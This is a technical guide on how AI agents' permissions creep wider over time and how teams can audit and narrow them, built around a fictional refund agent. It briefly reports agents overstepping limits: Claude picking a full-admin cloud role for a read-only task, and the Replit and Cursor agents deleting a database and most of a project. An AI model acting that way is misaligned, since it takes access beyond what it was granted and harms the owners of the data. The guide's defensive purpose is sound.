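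Default-deny slows the growth of permissions, since somebody has to grant each one, but doesn't stop it, because people request permissions they lack and rarely ask to give up ones they don't use. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) notes that in ordinary computer systems, excess access may go unnoticed until an attacker exploits it.

### Repairs that grant more than the refused call needed

Permissions often widen when an engineer edits a policy to allow a legitimate call that it blocked, because several different edits will make the call work. Shen and colleagues give the example of Alice, a volunteer who needs to read the 2021 applications on a web server, in a directory that only staff can open. The administrator could write new settings for that one directory, but it is easier to let Alice read the applications from every year, or to add her to the staff group, which gives her all the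 group's other rights too. All three edits remove the error, so retrying Alice's request won't show which one the administrator made.

Administrators often weaken security when they fix access-denied errors. According to Shen and colleagues, 38.1% of the cases examined in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) introduced a security misconfiguration. Many of these misconfigurations came from trial and error, in which an administrator keeps changing settings until the error goes away. The 2017 study attributes much of the problem to error messages that don't explain why access was denied. Online advice can also be unsafe. In one forum thread about the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to switch off its access control completely.

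If agent policies had the same rate and each repair were independent, the chance of at least one excessive grant after five repairs would be 1 − (1 − 0.381)^5, or about 91%. Nobody has measured the rate for agents, and it could be lower for a policy as short as the refund agent's, where an engineer can read every rule before editing one.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether better information would help. They gave 20 people, 11 of them professionals, five real access problems to solve. Without help, 44.0% of the fixes were insecure. The figure fell to 2.0% when a tool listed the possible repairs, kept each as narrow as it could, and showed what other access each would allow. Participants using the tool also took 62% less time to diagnose the problems. The study was small, and the researchers had built the tool, but a drop that large suggests that most of the broad fixes weren't deliberate,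 since people chose narrower ones once they could see them.

Cedar reports which forbid rule blocked a call, but when it denies a call by default because no permit rule matches, it has no rule to report, so the engineer doesn't learn which condition failed. It is then tempting to find out by deleting conditions until the call goes through.

Agents also sometimes grant more access than a task requires. Anthropic reports that an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode's classifier caught the mismatch. Without that check, the task would have looked complete, because the administrative role also allows reading billing data.

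### "Don't ask again"

One click can turn an ask rule into a permit rule. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project. The approval prompt showed a generated script and offered the answer "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so saving that answer would also let Codex use it on other files later without asking.

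When a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", they approve the current call, which they can at least look at, along with future calls that the agent hasn't proposed yet, perhaps in a different task with a different model. Approval fatigue makes this option attractive because it means fewer prompts.

Saving a user's answer to a permission prompt doesn't have to widen access. The same researchers' file system, YoloFS, attaches the saved answer to a file path instead of a command, and the answer can be a refusal. If a script tries to read the user's private login key, the user can choose "deny and do not ask again", and the refusal then applies to any command that tries to read the file.

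Most saved rules for Claude Code's shell are very broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule allowing shell commands as of June 2026. Five percent had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for an interpreter, such as `python:*`, which Anthropic calls essentially equivalent. If the last two figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that is close to unlimited.

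The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell.

These figures come from Anthropic's case for auto mode. They count users with at least one rule, so they can't show whether any one person's list kept growing. They also describe Claude Code before auto mode became the default. Auto mode now suspends the broadest rules while it runs.

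Auto mode suspends rules such as `python:*` but leaves them in the settings files, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user may have to switch for the riskiest jobs, such as sending code outside the organisation. Someone who leaves auto mode to send one file to a contractor also brings back the `python:*` rule written months earlier, which they may have forgotten.

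### Exceptions that outlast their reason

Sometimes a user removes a limit for one job and means to restore it afterwards. Nothing goes wrong when the job ends, so nothing reminds them to do it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes a report of a Cursor user who switched off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Products can encourage users to make exceptions. Several coding agents run commands in a sandbox and, when one fails there, offer to run it again outside. Researchers found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox altogether, which exempts every command instead of just the one that failed.

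Of the 290 reports in the study, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing any damage. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290. Rigid policies contributed to 130, either by allowing too much or by blocking so much that users went around them. Among the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved some permanent loss.

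The risk of a wide permission can't be calculated from these numbers, because people write reports when something goes wrong, and nobody counted the users who switched off the same protection without losing a file. The researchers also didn't measure how long each permission had been in place, so only a few cases, such as the Cursor one, show that someone relaxed a limit some time before the harm. The reports do help explain why excess access lasts. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the cases where the researchers knew when they became aware of it. Damage such as a missing project folder is obvious, but removing a protection has no effect until the agent does something the protection would have stopped.

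Wang and colleagues cite a better-known case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during a development task. The case shows the damage excess access can do, but it is weaker evidence of permissions widening over time, because nothing in their account suggests the access was ever narrower.

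### Access that grows while the rules stay the same

An agent can also gain access without anyone editing a rule. A rule that permits a group of tools covers whatever the group contains at the time of the call, so the person who maintains the group decides what the rule permits.

A single tool can grow in the same way, as `email_send` would if it gained a CC field. An addition to a tool's results is harder to catch than a new argument. Suppose the developers of `order_read` make it return the customer's phone number and saved addresses as well as the order. The agent's request stays the same, so the decision point still permits it, even though the response now reveals more about the customer.

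Permissions also widen when a team reuses a role for a second agent. Assigning an existing role takes a minute, while writing a new policy might take an afternoon. The new agent receives every permission the role has accumulated, including any that someone added for a task it will never perform. The Cedar guide warns that reusing names can cause the same problem by accident.

### From three tools to seven in five steps

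The refund agent shows how these mechanisms combine. It starts with the four Cedar rules and the engineer's eight tests, which include a deny test for only one of the nine tools the agent doesn't need.

**Step 1.** The shop holds a sale on expensive furniture and expects larger refunds, so it raises the refund limit from $500 to $1,000. The test for a refund of exactly $500 fails because its expected result is a refusal. The support manager has approved the new limit, so the engineer changes the expected result to "allow". Nobody lowers the limit when the sale ends.

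**Step 2.** A customer complains that she never got a reply. The model had written her address with a capital letter, so the email rule refused the message. The engineer deletes the rule's condition on the recipient instead of converting both addresses to the same case, and the reply goes out. The test for an email to a stranger now fails. The manager hears that the change lets replies reach customers and agrees to change that test's expected result to "allow" as well.

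**Step 3.** Customers keep asking where their parcels are. The shop's server already labels four tools as lookups, for orders, deliveries, stock and customer profiles, so the engineer replaces the `order_read` rule with one for the whole group:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action in Action::"lookup",
  resource
);
```

The agent can use the delivery lookup, but it also gets the stock and profile tools because the existing group includes them. All eight tests still pass because none covers the three new tools. If the shop had limited `order_read` to the customer's own orders, this change would probably remove that condition too, because a stock record has no customer.

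**Step 4.** The server's owner adds `customer_export`, which returns every customer's record in one call. The owner labels it a lookup because it only reads data. The gateway builds the group from the server's labels, so the refund agent can use the new tool immediately. No policy file has changed, but the group rule permits this thirteenth tool, which the original policy would have blocked.

**Step 5.** Another team launches a chat agent that answers delivery questions on the shop's website. In the shop's identity system, `refund-agent` is a role, and the gateway sends the role's name to the decision point as the principal. The team gives the chat agent the `refund-agent` role because that role already includes the delivery lookup. The tests pass again, and the decision log now records both agents under the same name.

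| Step | What someone changed | Tools the role may use | Test that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | 3 of 12 | None |
| 1. Limit raised to $1,000 | Refund rule | 3 of 12 | Refund of exactly $500 |
| 2. Recipient condition dropped | Email rule | 3 of 12 | Email to a stranger |
| 3. Lookup group permitted | `order_read` rule | 6 of 12 | None |
| 4. Bulk export added | Label on the server | 7 of 13 | None |
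| 5. Second agent added | Role assignment | 7 of 13, for two agents | None |

A count of the agent's tools would not reveal the first two steps, because they widened what the agent could do with tools it already had. The tests missed the other three steps. If a script had generated a deny test for every unneeded tool on the server's list, those tests would have failed at step 3, and also at step 4 if the script had been rerun after the server changed.

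The harm also comes from combinations of permissions that no single reviewer saw. When the engineer dropped the recipient condition, they were thinking about replies to customers, and the agent could read only orders. The server's owner may not have known that any agent could send email. After step 5, a website visitor who manipulates the chat agent could make it export the whole customer list and email it to any address. The chat agent can also issue refunds of up to $999.99, although its job is to tell customers where their parcels are.

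The solver would have reported the policy as more permissive at each of the first three steps, and the policy's owner would have had to approve each change. In this story, the owner had a reason to approve every one. The solver would have compared each version only with the one just before it, so no report would have shown all three changes (the $1,000 limit, the open recipient field and the lookup group) against the original policy.

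The edited tests make the wider permissions harder to reverse. The suite now checks that the policy allows a refund of exactly $500, so an engineer who restores the old limit will see a test fail. Someone who doesn't remember the sale might reasonably conclude that the lower limit is the mistake.

### Whether wider access is earned trust

A more favourable explanation for much of this growth may be that users give an agent more freedom because it has worked well, just as an employer gives a reliable employee more responsibility.

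Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best evidence for this view. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic considers the gradual rise a sign of growing trust. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) This suggests that experienced users had not simply stopped paying attention.

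Results inside Anthropic fit this explanation too. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes an agent that adapts its autonomy to the user, adds that developers often discover how much oversight they want only after working with an agent for a while. When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so some of the later widening may just be users switching from the default to the setting they prefer.

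The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one, but users who have switched on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting the agent. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace rejections. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The comparison may also partly be between different kinds of people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start, and people who had a bad experience with the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions.

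In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Fear of a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Experienced users seem to watch the work, but that doesn't mean they check whether the agent still needs all its permissions.

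Users also have to interrupt in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a single tool call may take a fraction of that. A user can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong module, but a user who reads that the agent has sent an email is too late to stop it.

Wu and colleagues found no significant link between giving agents more autonomy and adding safeguards in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard they tested. Such a link might be expected if users widened access because they had weighed the risk. Developers who reported granting more autonomy approved actions without close review more often in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no record of actions on which to base their trust. They may have been judging the agent by its code. These are correlations, so they can't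 show what caused what.

Trust probably explains part of why users loosen their settings, but much less of how far the new permissions reach. A developer who has watched an agent run the test suite a hundred times has good reason to let it keep doing so. The rule `python:*` allows any Python command, which is far more than the developer has watched the agent do. The rule also stays in the settings file when the provider replaces the model, although the developer's experience was with the old one.

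To track trust more closely, permissions would have to shrink when the evidence about an agent got worse. *Soei* (2026) proposes such a scheme for coding agents, with levels ranging from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent reaches a level for a given class of tasks only when its test results meet that level's requirements. The system automatically demotes the agent if later tests or production evidence push a measure past its threshold, for instance after a model upgrade. A saved allow rule would stay in force after the same upgrade, however badly the new model behaved.

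## Finding and removing permissions that have crept in

A saved rule stays in force until someone removes it, so narrowing an agent's permissions takes a deliberate review. The refund agent is due for one because its role now covers seven of the shop's 13 tools, refunds of up to $999.99 and email to any address. The website's chat agent has the same role. The review has five steps, starting with a comparison that a solver can make in seconds and ending with changes that may take weeks to try out.

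### 1. Compare the policy with a dated baseline

The release pipeline's comparisons catch sudden changes but not slow ones. Suppose the shop's approvers accept any rise in the refund limit of up to 20%, and someone requests a 20% rise every quarter. After a year the limit has more than doubled, from $500 to about $1,037 ($500 × 1.2⁴), but each report has shown only a 20% rise.

A baseline policy is a dated version that the team has reviewed in full and compares every later version with. For the refund agent, it is the original four rules. The pipeline's latest report covers only the most recent edit, which permitted the group of lookup tools, while the comparison with the baseline covers everything since:

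| Call | Latest pipeline report | Comparison with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Refund of $640 | No change | Newly allowed |
| Email to a stranger | No change | Newly allowed |
| Delivery, stock and profile lookups | Newly allowed | Newly allowed |
| Export of all customer records | Tool didn't exist yet | Newly allowed |

The baseline has to include more than the rules. The export tool became available through a label on the server, and the chat agent got its access through a role assignment, so neither change appears in a policy file. The shop should save the rules together with the schema, the tool definitions and labels, the list of agents in each role, and the tests, all under the same date. It can then run the old tests on the current policy. Today's suite passes because the engineer changed two expected results to "allow", but the original suite fails on the $500 refund and on the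 email to a stranger.

A team that updates its baseline after every approved change is again comparing each version only with the one before it. The team should set a new baseline only after a full review, and keep the old baselines.

### 2. Check the tools against the ones the team reviewed

A permitted tool can gain new capabilities while its rule stays the same, as `email_send` would if it gained a CC field. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real case from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands. Its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit. The next release added a `shell` argument that selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, so a compatibility check would have passed, but a rule written for one shell's syntax no longer determines what may run.

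A study of 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers found 580 changes to tools' arguments that kept old calls valid. Of these, 412 let an agent send something it couldn't send before. At least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the action runs. A few servers accounted for most of those 76, so the figure isn't a good estimate for MCP servers in general.

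The software that connects agents to tools doesn't reliably catch such changes. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and could determine how six behaved. None of the six prompted for approval again when a tool's arguments widened. One scanner compared only the tools' descriptions, so it gave no warning about a new argument.

A team can choose which changes trigger a new review. The study counted how many questions each choice would have raised about existing tools:

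| Ask for a new review when | Questions | What goes through without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
| The argument schema changes | 1,197 | New behaviour behind an unchanged schema, even with a new description |
| The schema may allow new values (the *SchemaCaps* rule) | 645 | New behaviour behind an unchanged or narrower schema |
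| Old calls may stop working | 617 | All 412 wider schemas |

The refund agent uses a handful of tools on the shop's own server, so the shop can require approval for every change. The *SchemaCaps* rule makes more sense for an agent with dozens of outside servers, whose owner would soon start approving changes without reading them if asked about every one. In both cases, the team should compare each tool's current definition with the one it reviewed, not with last week's copy.

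Checking a server's version number isn't enough to detect changes in how its tools behave. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks, and seven tools changed their behaviour while every recorded server version stayed the same. A team can run a similar check by repeating a few harmless calls, though it will get some false alarms. One file-listing tool in the study seemed to change only because the researchers' machine had changed.

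Teams can't rely on public registries to track changes to tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that the registry doesn't version tool definitions. Among servers with more than one registered version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. The team should recheck every server, including those that haven't changed before. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the servers with past changes leaves too many changes unchecked.

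### 3. List the permissions nobody uses

Usage records can reveal a permission that was too wide from the start, which comparison with a baseline can't. Cloud providers have tools for this, such as IAM Access Analyzer, which reviews permissions in AWS accounts.

1. The team creates an analyser and chooses a tracking period. AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* allows anything from 1 to 365 days. The analyser judges only permissions that have existed for the whole period, so it doesn't flag one that somebody granted last week.
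2. The analyser lists roles, passwords and access keys that nobody has used. For roles in use, it lists the services and actions they haven't touched.
3. The reviewer requests a narrower policy for a role. In the example in AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations*, a role has three policies. The recommendation is to remove one completely, replace the wildcards in another with a list of specific actions, and keep two of the four actions in the last, along with its condition on the caller's network address.
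4. The reviewer checks the recommendation, creates the narrower policy and detaches the old one.

The underlying AWS records count every attempt to reach a service, including refused ones, so a service can look used even if no attempt succeeded. For individual actions, the records cover management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource, but not operations on the data itself. They also leave out `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to another service, which can be used to gain wider access.

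The analyser reads cloud permissions, not Cedar rules, so the shop has to count the refund agent's calls in its own decision log. The shop should count them by condition as well as by tool. The agent uses `order_refund` every day, but the log may contain no refund above $500 since the furniture sale ended.

Before counting, the shop has to give the chat agent its own identity. As long as both agents appear in the log as `refund-agent`, every refund makes it look as though the chat agent's role needs permission to issue refunds. A shared permission can also look unnecessary if a reviewer checks only one of the people who have it. In AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information*, an employee doesn't use two services that his group can reach, but other members of the group might.

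It also helps to separate permissions the agent once used from those it never needed, as *CreepScope* (2026) does in its measurements. The shop needs a way to end exceptions, such as the larger refund limit, when their purpose has passed. It also needs narrower grants, because the stock and profile lookups never had a purpose.

#### Unused doesn't mean unneeded

Suppose the shop also has a bookkeeping agent that exports the year's payments for the auditors every 31 December. With a 90-day window, its export permission looks unused from the end of March until the job runs again. If the shop removes unused permissions automatically, the job fails on 31 December, when few people are around to fix it.

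Security Hub's window for finding unused access is fixed at 90 days, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*. The separate analyser can look back at most 365 days, so a yearly job that runs two days late would still lose its permission. AWS records which services a role has used and keeps those records for at least 400 days, so a reviewer can look further back by hand.

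AWS itself lists similar cases. A 28-day window can flag a monthly backup's permissions as unused. A deployment pipeline may need its permissions again to change or delete what it created, and a disaster recovery role may go unused for years.

This is a good objection to automatic removal, but it doesn't justify keeping every idle permission. A reviewer can ask the owner which job needs the permission and when that job next runs. If nobody can name a job, the permission should go. If someone can, the decision depends on what the permission could be used for in the meantime. The payments export would be valuable to an attacker all year, so the shop should grant it in the last week of December and let it expire in January. A disaster recovery role should usually keep its access, because a missing permission could delay recovery during an outage. A yearly drill would confirm that the role still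 works.

The analyser can skip roles with a chosen tag, but it then ignores everything in them. The year-end job should therefore have its own role, with nothing else in it.

### 4. Infer the policy in force from the access log

A policy file contains the rules for one component, while an access log records what the whole system allowed. So P-DIFF, the tool that infers a policy from such logs, can reveal changes that no reviewed file contains. It needs four facts about each access: who made it, what they did, what they acted on and whether the system allowed it (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics*).

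P-DIFF stores the inferred rules in a decision tree. The tree sorts accesses by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the recipient is a stranger, until each access reaches an end point called a leaf. In an ordinary decision tree, each leaf holds the share of its accesses that the system allowed. If a rule changed halfway through the log, the leaf might show 50% allowed and 50% denied, which describes neither the old rule nor the new one. In P-DIFF's time-changing decision tree, each leaf holds the results in date order, which shows when the rule changed.

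The harder part is choosing the conditions. P-DIFF uses a measure called the change-count, which is the number of times the result switches between one access and the next. With 1 for one result and 0 for the other:

```
change-count = |y2 − y1| + |y3 − y2| + ... + |yn − y(n−1)|
```

At each branch, P-DIFF picks the condition that reduces the total change-count the most. Take six emails from around the time the engineer deleted the recipient condition:

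| Email | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stranger | Deny |
| 2 | Customer | Allow |
| 3 | Stranger | Deny |
| 4 | Customer | Allow |
| 5 | Stranger | Allow |
| 6 | Customer | Allow |

The result switches three times in the full list. Splitting the list by recipient leaves one switch among the emails to strangers and none among those to customers. In the strangers' leaf, the rule changed from deny to allow between emails 3 and 5.

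Once P-DIFF has a tree, it compares each new access with the result the tree predicts. When the results differ, by default it alerts an administrator only if the system now allows something it used to deny. P-DIFF also reports accesses with a value that hasn't appeared before, such as a new file.

Xiang and colleagues tested it on logs from five systems, training it on the first 70% of each period and looking for changes in the rest:

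| System | Period | Accesses | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2 weeks | 369 million | 25 of 25 | 0 |
| Research centre's website | 11 months | 5.9 million | 16 of 18 | 5 |
| University course website | 11 months | 3.8 million | 17 of 18 | 3 |
| Company firewall | 3 hours | 100,000 | 18 of 21 | 4 |
| Research group's website | 1 month | 32,000 | 17 of 17 | 0 |

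Across five systems, P-DIFF detected 93 of 99 changes and raised 12 false alarms. Only Wikipedia's changes were real. The other four systems had no record of policy changes, so the researchers invented random ones and rewrote the logged results to match. Real administrators' changes may be harder or easier to detect.

After an incident, P-DIFF can also find the change that first made a particular access possible. It identified the right change for 283 of 303 accesses. Most of the misses involved rarely used resources, or rules that P-DIFF had inferred for a whole directory when they applied to only part of it.

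Like a replay of logged calls, P-DIFF can find only permissions that somebody has tried to use. It would not report access to `customer_export` until the first call, when the data might already have been exported. Its conditions can also only test whether two values are equal, so the shop would have to log refunds in bands, such as "$500 or more".

The refund agent has one short policy that a solver can check completely, so P-DIFF would add little. P-DIFF is more useful for an agent that uses a database, a cloud account and a file server, each with its own rules and administrator.

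### 5. Narrow in log-only mode, then enforce

The review now has a list of permissions to remove, which isn't simply everything added since the baseline. Customers really do ask where their parcels are, so the refund agent should keep the delivery lookup. The shop can remove the rest in this order:

1. Forbid `customer_export` immediately. Nobody has used it, and one call could leak every customer's record, so a trial isn't worth the risk.
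2. Add log-only forbid rules for the stock and profile lookups, for refunds of $500 or more, and for emails to anyone but the customer. The gateway should first convert addresses to lower case, or the complaint that caused the email change will return.
3. Examine every real call that these rules would have refused. Each one is either a need that the review missed or a call that the agent shouldn't make.
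4. Enforce the forbid rules, then replace the broad permit rules with narrow ones.
5. Have the solver confirm that the new policy allows nothing beyond the baseline except the delivery lookup, and save it as the next baseline.

The log-only trial would probably miss the year-end export, just as the list of unused permissions does. Only the owner's answer covers it.

### Exceptions that end and limits that others guard

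The sale raised the refund limit for good because someone had to remember to lower it. An exception with an end date doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The engineer could have left the $500 rule alone and added a second permit rule:

```
// Furniture sale. Owner: support manager. Ends 31 January 2027.
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"order_refund",
  resource
)
when { context.today < 20270201 &&
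       context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
       context.input.amount_cents < 100000 };
```

From 1 February the rule matches nothing, and the $500 limit applies again. The date has to come from the gateway's clock. If the date is missing, the rule errors and Cedar skips it, which ends the exception early rather than extending it. A deny test for a $640 refund dated 1 February will fail if a later edit removes or extends the end date.

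Deny tests need an owner other than the person who wants the change. The refund agent's tests had an approval step, but it didn't help because the approver, the support manager, wanted both changes. Someone outside the support team, such as a security engineer, should have to approve any change from "deny" to "allow". The request should state the new permission in plain words, such as "The agent may email anyone."

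An agent shouldn't be able to widen its own permissions either. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocks changes to the agent's permission settings by default. But the classifier is a model and misses some actions, so the agent's account should also have no write access to the policy, the tests, the tool labels or the role assignments. This is easy to arrange for the refund agent, whose policy is on the gateway. A coding agent's settings may be in the project folder it edits, in which case the team should move them out or make them read-only.

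### Denial messages and minimal repairs

When a program wrongly refuses access, better error messages can prevent many of the overly broad permissions people grant to fix the problem. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, studied refusals in five widely used server programs. At default settings, the programs logged nothing at between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places where they could refuse access. Many existing messages left out who was refused, what they had tried to do or what they had tried to reach.

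Shen and colleagues built SECLOG, a tool that finds facts in a program's source code that are missing from its log messages, so that developers can add them. They then gave 32 administrators six real access problems each. Half saw the original messages and half saw the improved ones. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes in 96 attempts with the original messages, and one in 96 with the improved messages. The improved messages also cut diagnosis time by 64.2%.

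In one problem, a database user lacked only one privilege, the rather obscure `REFERENCES`, and the original message said only that permission was denied. Half of the administrators who saw that message ended up granting the user every privilege on the table.

A clearer error message doesn't always lead to a better fix. In the user study of the repair tool Multiview, one error message explained that a search permission was missing somewhere along a file path. Three participants without the tool looked the message up online and copied a command that opened the directories to every user.

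Multiview also proposes repairs. It switches checks off and retries the refused request to find out which ones blocked it. It then tries relaxing each of those for the person, the action or the resource, and drops any repair that grants more than another of the same kind. Finally, it replays other requests to list what else each remaining repair would allow. It found usable repairs for 89 of the 112 real cases that Shen and colleagues tried. Most of its failures involved components or add-on modules that it didn't cover. Only one participant with Multiview's report made an insecure fix, and that person had ignored its list of side effects.

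Nobody has run these studies on agent policies, but the method carries over easily to a policy as small as the refund agent's. When no permit rule matches, the gateway can check the permit rules for the same tool again and record which condition failed:

```
refused:    refund-agent, email_send, ticket 2291
closest:    "Email the customer who opened the ticket"
failed on:  "Anna@Example.com" does not equal "anna@example.com"
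```

An engineer who sees this will probably fix the capital letters instead of deleting the condition. The details belong in the engineers' log, not in the agent's refusal message.

### Broad rules that auto mode sets aside

Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad permit rules because permit rules normally take effect before the classifier. A rule that allowed every Python command would keep the riskiest commands from reaching the classifier. Auto mode suspends rules that allow unrestricted shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby, and rules for package managers' run commands. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

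The list can include only the patterns that Anthropic knows can run arbitrary code. A rule that allows a company's own build script permits almost anything if the agent can edit the script, even though the rule looks narrow. A reviewer should delete the rules that auto mode suspends, since they stay in the settings files, then check whether each remaining rule allows a program whose code or configuration the agent can change.

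### What to chart each month

A full review every month would be too much work for most teams, but a script can collect a few counts. These are the refund agent's figures before its review, assuming that only the delivery lookup is in use among the added tools:

| Measure | Refund agent | A rise suggests | A fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of call that the baseline refused and the policy now allows | 6 | Access is growing, even if each change was small | Narrowing worked, or someone replaced the baseline |
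| Permitted tools with no calls in 90 days | 3 of 7 | Grants are too broad or have outlived their purpose | Someone removed them, or the agent has started using them |
| Exceptions with no end date or past it | 1 | Temporary access is becoming permanent | Owners are closing exceptions, or have stopped recording them |
| Deny tests that now expect "allow" | 2 | People are changing tests to fit the policy | Someone restored a limit or deleted the test |
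| Legitimate calls refused, per 1,000 | Not yet counted | The policy is too narrow, or the job has changed | The rules fit better, or they have become too wide |

The number of wrong refusals needs the most careful interpretation, because support staff notice these refusals and will want fewer of them. Deleting the recipient condition reduced the number immediately. A team should treat a drop as an improvement only if the number of newly allowed calls hasn't risen in the same month.
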